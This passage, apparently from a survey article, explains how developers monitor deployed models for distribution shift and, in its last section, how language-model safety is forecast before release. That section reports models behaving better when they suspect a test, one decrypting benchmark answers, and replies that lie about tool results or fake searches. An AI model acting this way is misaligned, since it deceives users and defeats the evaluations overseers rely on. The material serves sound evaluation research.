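No method that uses only these inputs can tell the three cases apart, however many live examples it has. This matters because switching to a model that follows the intended signal would raise accuracy from 35% to 77.5% if the shortcut had reversed, but lower it from 90% to 39.7% if the intended signal had broken. Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 82.6% in all three cases, which is correct only in the last.

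Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Even developers who know the training distribution and the live inputs perfectly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P(y | x) in live use. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift.

Suppose 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have a symptom, and a model classifies people as sick if they have it and healthy if they don't. When 10% of patients are sick, 26% have the symptom and the model is right 80% of the time. If the share with the symptom then rises to half, the effect on accuracy depends on the cause. If an epidemic has made half the patients sick, the model is still right 80% of the time. But if doctors have started referring people because they have the symptom, the chance of disease given the symptom stays at 31%,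 and accuracy falls to 64%.

There are methods for each of these shifts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) mentions one that estimates changes in label frequency from unlabelled data. It would estimate that half the patients are sick in both cases, which is correct for the epidemic, but only 17% of the referred patients are sick. Importance weighting, which counts a held-out case more heavily if similar cases have become more common, would give the correct 64% for the referred patients but the wrong answer for the epidemic. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume, as importance weighting does, that P(y | x) has not changed.

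Other assumptions can also identify which signal broke. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that assumes several classifiers make independent errors and do better than chance. Suppose the two-signal example had a third signal with a correlation of 0.5 with the label and independent errors. If the shortcut, S, had reversed, the third signal would agree with the intended signal, Z, in 64% of cases and with S in 42.5%. If Z had broken instead, the third signal would agree with Z in 45% and with S in 70%. Developers who assumed that at least two of the three signals beat chance could then identify the broken one. But a third classifier trained on data from the same hospital would probably rely on the same shortcut, so it would agree with S whether or not S was right. Without such an assumption, developers need labels for some live cases.

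### D3M: alarms from alternative models

Many shifts in the inputs are harmless, and users soon ignore a monitor that raises an alarm for all of them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to raise alarms only when accuracy falls. D3M compares the deployed model with alternative models that should fit the training data about as well. If the alternatives disagree with it much more often on live cases than on held-out ones, the training data no longer determine the right answers.

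1. **Train.** Developers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible class scores for each input, with a probability for each, instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model's answer is the most likely class after averaging over this range.
2. **Calibrate.** They take m held-out inputs without their labels, draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the last layer, and record how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers. They keep the highest of the 5,000 disagreement rates, then repeat the procedure on 1,000 random batches to learn how high this maximum normally gets.
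3. **Deploy.** They calculate the maximum disagreement rate for m live inputs and raise an alarm if it is at or above a high quantile of the normal values.

With ȳ for the deployed model's answers and ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th alternative set, the statistic and the alarm rule are

$$\phi=\max_{k}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\right],\qquad \text{alarm if }\ \phi_{\text{live}}\ge \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_{1000}).$$

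If the live inputs still come from the training source, the false-alarm rate should be about α. The main tests set α at 10% and used three shifts already known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a heart disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The other two shifts used the re-created CIFAR-10 photographs and cancer tissue from a new hospital. The table gives the share of batches that raised an alarm, by batch size.

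| Data | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Best other method at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Re-created photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 83% |
| Cancer tissue | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

D3M needs about 100 or 200 cases to be dependable on the first two datasets. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs. The 98% in the last column is from the joint input test that trains a classifier to tell old cases from new. On the re-created photographs, the same test raised an alarm for only 4% of batches of 50, so its success depends heavily on the data. Among the other methods, Detectron did best on the photographs and the tissue data. It also uses disagreement, but unlike D3M, it has to keep the training data and retrain models after release.

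These detection rates are probably higher than a hospital could expect. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected harmful shifts, but a hospital has no examples of its future shift to tune on. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on fresh data from the training source, and counted only those runs. This is a smaller concern, because a hospital could do the same check before release.

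The researchers also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, where the task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, through 2021, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then applied to groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the drop. The results for the later years are therefore the better evidence that D3M can avoid false alarms when a change is harmless.

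D3M avoids the ambiguity in the two-signal example by assuming that the rule connecting inputs to labels is the same in training and live use. If this holds and accuracy falls, the true rule is an alternative that fits the training data but disagrees with the deployed model more often than before. A thorough enough search for such alternatives could therefore provide evidence of the fall without labels.

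Showing that an alarm means lower accuracy is harder, because an alternative model may disagree with the deployed model on cases where the deployed model is right. The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement implies more errors. Disagreement must rise by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event) between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance. This means the condition can't hold when the inputs have shifted. An alarm is therefore better evidence that the model's accuracy has become uncertain than that it has fallen.

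D3M can also miss a fall in performance when the alternative models disagree with the deployed model as much on training data as on live data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate, even with unlimited data. They recommend training a more accurate model in the first place, which limits how much the alternatives can disagree with it.

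In the two-signal example, suppose D3M's last layer gave the same probabilities as the trained model. An alternative answer would then differ from the model's own in 10% of held-out cases and about 17% of live ones. Given enough cases, D3M should therefore raise an alarm, whether the model's accuracy was 35%, 82.6% or 90%.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Other methods try to estimate accuracy directly. The simplest, average confidence, uses the model's mean confidence on live cases as its estimated accuracy. Garg and colleagues improved on this with average thresholded confidence (ATC). Developers choose a threshold so that the share of held-out cases with confidence below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of live cases below that threshold is the estimated live error rate. In tests on re-created and redrawn versions of ImageNet photographs,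 ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Its errors were much larger, averaging 11 and 18 points, on two datasets where familiar categories contained new kinds of members, such as breeds absent from training.

ATC can work even if the model relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues prove this for a model with a two-valued shortcut and an intended feature that varies in strength but always points to the right label. The model makes mistakes only when the shortcut is wrong and the intended feature is weak. The shortcut is also wrong in every case below the threshold. If cases where the shortcut is wrong become three times as common, the errors and the cases below the threshold both triple, so the estimate stays correct. This depends on the intended feature keeping the same range of strengths. If its strongest values disappear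 in live use, ATC overestimates accuracy.

When the intended signal is noisy, ATC's estimate can be far off. The two-signal model has only two levels of confidence, so ATC has to split the less confident cases at random to match the 10% held-out error rate. It would then estimate live accuracy at 79%, though the true figure could be 35% or 90%.

Baek and colleagues extended the straight-line trend of Miller and colleagues from accuracy to agreement. They found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows almost the same line:

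$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_P)+b \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+b.$$

Developers can estimate a and b from agreement, which they can measure without labels, and use them to convert a validation score into an estimate of live accuracy. For a model with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the re-created CIFAR-10 images, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, from the paper's comparison.

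| Shifted data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two models | ATC | Agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created photographs | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 2.9 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Cancer tissue | 13.3 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife photographs | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

A poor fit in the agreement line is also a sign, visible without labels, that the estimates are less reliable. The line's R² was 0.995 for the satellite images, but only 0.23 for the cancer tissue and 0.42 for the wildlife photographs, where the estimates were less reliable. The link between the two lines is an empirical regularity that held for neural networks but not for other kinds of model. The evidence for it also comes from the kind of benchmark in which, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, shortcuts mostly keep working. If all the available networks follow the same shortcut, they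 can agree with each other while their accuracy collapses. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

### Newer estimators and their assumptions

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures that need no labels from the new data. The best overall combined the model's confidence with how evenly its answers spread over the possible classes. Each row of a matrix P holds the model's probabilities for one of n cases and k classes, and the measure is

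$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two classes, the measure is 1 if the model is certain every time and splits its answers evenly, about 0.71 if it is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.5 if it gives both classes a probability of 50% every time.

Across several image collections, this measure tracked one model's accuracy on different test sets with an average R² of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for ATC. The advantage was larger for ranking models on cancer tissue from a new hospital, where its rank correlation with true performance was 0.77 and ATC's was 0.11. The method assumes the true classes are fairly balanced, and it became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. In the two-signal example, the measure would fall from 0.91 to 0.85 whether the shortcut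 had reversed or the intended signal had broken.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the training data's label frequencies as a fixed reference for the detector's outputs. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true value, and they were steadier than the detector's average confidence as its outputs drifted. A fixed reference should help as long as the live labels keep roughly the same frequencies, but it could mislead if one kind of target became much more common.

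*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model on earlier labeled datasets to predict accuracy from a description of the shift. Because it learns from those datasets instead of using a fixed formula, it depends on the new shift resembling earlier ones. Garg and colleagues had tested a simpler version of this idea, using a formula fitted to shifts within familiar kinds of object. On unfamiliar kinds, its average error was 13 points, compared with 10 for ATC without any such fitting.

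Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, point out that agreement between models can rise even when their answers are consistently wrong. Their method, FRAP, therefore adds a foundation model that had no part in the original training. FRAP rescales the foundation model's probabilities to match the deployed model's typical confidence, averages the two sets of probabilities with more weight on the more confident model, and checks how closely the deployed model matches this average.

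With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. With a different foundation model the error was 7.3, so changing the outside model made a larger difference (0.8 points) than FRAP's improvement over the earlier method (0.2 points). An outside model is most likely to help if it doesn't share the deployed model's shortcut, but the averaging gives more weight to a confident model even when it is wrong, which limits this benefit.

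*ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups come from a strong spurious correlation between an attribute and the label. The researchers then tested five methods within single categories of a collection of pictures in different styles, where no such correlation could affect the classifier. The methods' rankings again matched true performance fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Testing within one category changes the task in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that these methods are least reliable when a model depends on a shortcut.

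## Checking live cases against true labels

After the shift in the two-signal example, the unlabelled data were equally consistent with a live accuracy of 35%, 82.6% or 90%. A few true labels can rule out most of these possibilities if developers use a known rule to choose which cases to label. A set of live cases chosen and labelled this way is called an audit sample.

### Random samples and their size

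The simplest way to choose live cases for labelling is to pick them at random, with every case equally likely to be chosen. The share of sampled cases that the model gets right then estimates its live accuracy, without any assumption about what has changed since validation.

Developers can detect a collapse in accuracy with very few labels. Suppose they label ten random cases and raise an alarm if the model got six or fewer right. They will catch a fall in accuracy from 90% to 35% about 97% of the time, and will get a false alarm about 1.3% of the time if accuracy is still 90%.

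Smaller falls take many more labels. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, developers need about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

labels. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250, and a fall from 90% to 87.5% takes about 950.

Developers can use an audit sample to measure how often the label still follows the shortcut, as well as the model's accuracy. The two figures are the same for the model in the example, which always outputs the shortcut S, but most models also use other features. At the hospital that bought mobile X-ray machines for its wards, the share of "portable" scans that came from patients with pneumonia fell from 54.5% to 16%. If developers label 20 marked scans and raise an alarm when six or fewer come from patients with pneumonia, they will catch this change 97% of the time.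 If the share had stayed at 54.5%, they would raise a false alarm 2.4% of the time. This check can show that the mark has become a much weaker sign of pneumonia even if the model's other features have so far kept its accuracy up.

### Labelling the cases where the signals disagree

Labels are most informative where the shortcut and the intended signal, Z, give different answers. The table shows the share of cases where the shortcut is right, which is also the model's accuracy.

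| What happened | All cases | Signals disagree | Signals agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (validation) | 90% | 72% | 97% |
| The shortcut broke | 35% | 13.5% | 65% |
| The intended signal broke | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Only the mix of inputs changed | 82.6% | 72% | 97% |

Five labelled cases where the shortcut and the intended signal disagree are enough to tell which of the two is broken. If developers conclude that the shortcut is broken when it is right in two or fewer of the five, and that the intended signal is broken otherwise, they will be correct at least 98% of the time, whichever one is broken.

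Telling a broken intended signal from a change in the mix of inputs alone takes about 20 labelled disagreements. It would take about 140 labelled random cases, because the model's overall accuracies in the two situations, 90% and 82.6%, are so close. Disagreements also help detect small changes. Detecting the fall from 90% to 85% takes 250 labels if the cases are random, but about 130 if they are all disagreements.

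To estimate overall accuracy, developers need labels for some of the agreeing cases as well as the disagreements. They then weight the accuracy in each group by its share of live cases, which they can count without labels. After the shortcut broke, overall accuracy would be 0.5825 × 13.5% (disagreements) + 0.4175 × 65% (agreeing cases), or 35%.

### Choosing cases that are likely to be errors

Real models rarely come with two clean signals to compare, but developers can still direct their labels to cases where errors seem likely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide live cases into groups and, within each group, favour cases with a high value of some score, such as the model's uncertainty. Their estimate of the error rate is

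$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in j}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

where w_j is the share of live cases in group j, n_j is the number labelled, q_i is the chance of drawing case i within its group, and p_i is what that chance would be if every case in the group were equally likely. An error that was half as likely to be drawn counts twice. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the score is a poor guide to errors, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

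With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's. The gains were usually smaller. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, favouring uncertain cases without grouping them did slightly worse than random sampling, while doing both reduced the squared error by about 40%. On another set of digits, favouring uncertain cases worked better without grouping.

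These experiments used ordinary test data, and after a shift a model's uncertainty may be a worse guide to which cases to label. In the two-signal example, sampling with the best weights based on the model's original confidence would require 27% fewer labels than random sampling before the shift. After the shortcut stops working, sampling with the same weights would require 13% more labels than random sampling, because the model is often wrong in cases where it is 97% confident.

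*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests borrowing from active learning, in which developers always label the case scored as most informative. This may find failures quickly, but no weighting can represent cases that had no chance of selection, so labels chosen this way don't give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

### Missing, late and altered labels

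Labels that arrive without special effort often come only from cases the model flagged. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of those 100 turn out to be ill. Another 18 ill patients are among the 900 it didn't flag, so it finds 82% of the ill patients. If a change raises the number it misses from 18 to 90, it finds only 47%, but the records of flagged patients look the same. Testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients, and counting each one ten times, would reveal the drop. Developers could expect to find about nine ill patients in that tenth, up from about two.

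Pinterest has a similar problem with content that breaks its rules, since many users don't report what they see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company instead takes a daily sample from everything that users viewed. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, but every item has some chance, including those without a score. The risk score never serves as the label. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports alone would be a poor measure.

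A language model labels Pinterest's sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Labelling errors then become part of the measurement. If the labeller detects a fraction r of true violations and wrongly marks a fraction f of harmless items, the measured rate m and the true rate θ are related by

$$m=r\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

With a true rate of 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f by having people check a random part of the sample. Errors matter for common outcomes too. If 5% of the labels in an audit are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, a model with 90% accuracy will appear to have 86%. This four-point gap is nearly as large as the fall that took 250 labels to detect.

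Late labels can bias an audit as well as delay it. When a model predicts death within 14 days, a death on day three can be labeled that day, but nobody can confirm a survival until day 14. An audit that used every label received so far would contain too many deaths. Developers should wait until 14 days have passed for every case in the sample.

Acting on a prediction can change the label itself. If treatment prevents half of the emergencies that a model predicts, warnings that would have been right 60% of the time will look right only 30% of the time. If it is ethically acceptable, developers can hide the model's output for a random share of cases and audit those separately. Otherwise, they may have to ask experts to judge what would have happened, which gives weaker labels.

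The meaning of a label may also change. Pinterest's labels follow the policy in force on the day, so a stricter policy would raise the measured rate of violations even if users saw the same content. Labelling one sample under both the old and new definitions would separate the effect of the new definition from any change in content.

### Looking at the results repeatedly

Even a test with a small chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one if developers keep repeating it. The ten-label test has a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, so developers who run it every week with new cases have a 49% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that the same problem arises when developers keep adding labels to a single sample and recalculating an ordinary confidence bound.

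Tests that allow repeated looks often take the form of a bet. A bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Suppose that in the two-signal example the bettor expects accuracy to fall from 90% to 35%. Each wrong answer multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.65/0.10 = 6.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.35/0.90 = 0.39. If accuracy is still 90%, the average multiplier is

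$$0.9\times\frac{0.35}{0.90}+0.1\times\frac{0.65}{0.10}=1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to gain. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth will ever reach c to at most 1/c, however long the betting goes on. Developers can check after every label, raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%. If accuracy has fallen to 35% by the time they start, two wrong answers in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

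Nobody knows the new accuracy in advance, and conformal martingales, which Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) extend in *WATCH*, do not require a guess. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error, and p is the case's rank among the scores so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distribution has not changed, every rank is equally likely, so multiplying the bettor's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5) is a fair bet for any fixed ε between −1 and 1. If recent cases have ranked as unusually strange, the bettor can choose ε to profit from that. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) studies the method on sequences of zeros and ones, which could be a model's record of right and wrong answers. It finds that existing versions work well in simple cases but leave much room for improvement.

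Podkopaev and Ramdas instead ignore harmless shifts. They calculate a lower bound on the live error rate that stays valid under continuous checking, and raise an alarm only when it exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. In a test on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

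Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The last two columns use a weaker guarantee, that the first false alarm will come after at least 20,000 cases on average.

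| Data | Conformal, strict | Error tracking, strict | Conformal, weaker | Error tracking, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

Under the strict guarantee, conformal martingales were about three to five times faster. Most of that advantage disappears under the weaker guarantee, which many developers would accept for a model they expect to replace within a few years. The methods also test for different things, since an ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for a harmless shift. WATCH reduces this problem by reweighting earlier cases to resemble recent inputs.

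WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a changed relation between inputs and labels. If both tests raise an alarm, it attributes them to an extreme change in the inputs. That could be a mistake in the two-signal example, because the broken shortcut changes the relation and also makes the signals disagree more often. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) separates the causes differently. It ranks each case only against others with the same label, so that a change in label frequencies doesn't count as evidence, and it tests the labels separately.

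A betting test can be slow to detect a shift that comes late. In the example with 90% and 35% accuracy, the bettor typically loses about half the remaining wealth with each label before the shift. After 100 of these labels, it takes almost 80 more to recover the losses and raise an alarm. To avoid this delay, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times. The bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can do fundamentally better. Their experiments used scores calculated from inputs rather than labels. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases, their method detected it two to five times faster than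 earlier methods.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy between causes

Once an audit confirms that performance has fallen, developers need to find out whether the cause is a change in the mix of inputs or in the relation between inputs and labels. Reweighting the old training data may be enough if only the mix has changed, but they probably need new labels or new features if the relation has changed.

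*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) illustrates the basic method with simulated credit scores. It measures how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who don't, then reweights the older data so that its inputs match the recent data. In one simulation, separation fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting alone gave 20.7%, so the change in inputs explained essentially all of the fall. In the other, separation fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the change in inputs explained none of it.

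Reweighting breaks down for inputs that hardly ever occurred in the older data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relations only on inputs that are common in both datasets. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates on input x before and after the shift, and let M be a distribution concentrated on the shared inputs, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Then

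$$\mathrm{err}_Q-\mathrm{err}_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_M[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

The size of each part depends on the method. A simpler method changes one thing at a time, and its result depends on which change comes first. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values, which average the results over every possible order. The methods split the 55-point fall in the two-signal example as follows, in percentage points.

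| Method | Changed inputs | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 7.4 | 47.6 |
| Change the relation first | 15.6 | 39.4 |
| Average of both orders | 11.5 | 43.5 |
| Shared inputs (Cai and colleagues) | 11.9 | 43.1 |

They all attribute most of the fall to the relation, but the share they attribute to the inputs varies by a factor of two. Two large changes can also cancel out, leaving a total of zero. If the intended signal had broken instead, changing the inputs first would lose 7.4 points, and then changing the relation would gain 7.4.

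In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the fall to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, which they had created by leaving out education, a factor that differs between the two states. Adding education back raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, people aged 25 or under were over-represented in the training data, and the method attributed the loss of accuracy mainly to the different mix of inputs. Reweighting the same data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Both repairs worked, but the researchers knew the cause in advance.

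Later work also estimates how much individual variables contributed to each kind of change. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. It was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Another model, which predicts whether people have public health insurance, was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome differed, with income contributing most. Feng and colleagues note that a large drop attributed to this relation can also come from a different definition of the outcome or from measurement errors. The size of the drop also doesn't show whether a shortcut or the intended signal has failed, so developers would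 still need to check each signal against the labels.

Accuracy can fall much more in part of the population than it does on average. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved another readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. Their method pointed to the number of emergency department visits as a cause of both kinds of change. When one feature causes both, it can mean that the feature's definition has changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected for the difference, the change in inputs no longer caused a statistically significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

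## Predicting how a language model will behave after release

An audit needs live cases, so it can find a problem only once the model is in use. Developers of language models want to know before release how often a new model will, for example, lie to users or help with a crime. They usually test it on prompts written for the test, or on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain that developers pick such prompts because they are likely to cause failures. The failure rate on them can therefore be correct yet very different from the rate in live use.

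The environment also differs in live use, where a model may work through hundreds of steps with a user's files and with tools that sometimes break. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues, but a tidy test environment may contain no such failures.

Tests also contain signs that they are tests, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. A model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well mainly when it sees such signs, they work like a shortcut, because they go with good conduct in the test data and are mostly missing afterwards. With M for misbehaviour and T for cases that the model treats as a test,

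$$P(M)=P(M\mid T)\,P(T)+P(M\mid \text{not }T)\,\bigl(1-P(T)\bigr).$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of all other cases. If it correctly classifies 99% of test cases, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.09%. If it misclassifies 5% of live cases as tests, its rate in live use is 9.55%, almost nine times as high.

A score can also be wrong because the model recognised the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. This is a form of leakage, since decrypting the answers doesn't measure the ability to search.

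### Benchmark scores and real work

Tests of ability have the same problem as tests of conduct. Benchmarks tend to leave out work that is hard to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set out to measure the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work at Epoch AI, a research group that also runs an index combining many benchmarks. They gave models tasks from the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of human staff.

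In October 2026 the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on these tasks. They were also close on the benchmark index, with 164 and 166 points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Their successors roughly tied on the index again, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that comparison met the standard for employees.

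A single index can hide differences even between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Equal overall scores are therefore weak evidence that two models will perform equally well on a particular job. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar for copies of one model with matching validation scores. The 17-point gap comes from the work of one small organisation, though, and could be different in another office.

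### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid artificial prompts altogether. Their method, deployment simulation, uses conversations with the current model (Y) to forecast how a candidate model (X) will behave.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. X writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
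4. They fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. A language model applies it to every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the rates.

For a category of misbehaviour c, the rate when X continues Y's conversations, r_c(X→Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate when users talk to X. The forecast assumes that future conversations will resemble recent ones, which is more plausible than assuming they will resemble a set of trick questions. It also assumes that X behaves in the simulation as it would in the live service.

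The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of its 20 categories, 11 concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the study can't show whether the forecasts hold for those uses.

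Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes every rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other, which covers only nine of the content categories, uses OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main forecasts are therefore "outcome-blinded", meaning the team couldn't have adjusted them to fit the results, but it didn't make them entirely before release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

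### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rates in the nine content categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Only the simulation was right in five cases. Three of these concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no violations from either the old or the new model and so gave no direction. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

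The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
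| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The worst failure is in the last row, on calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

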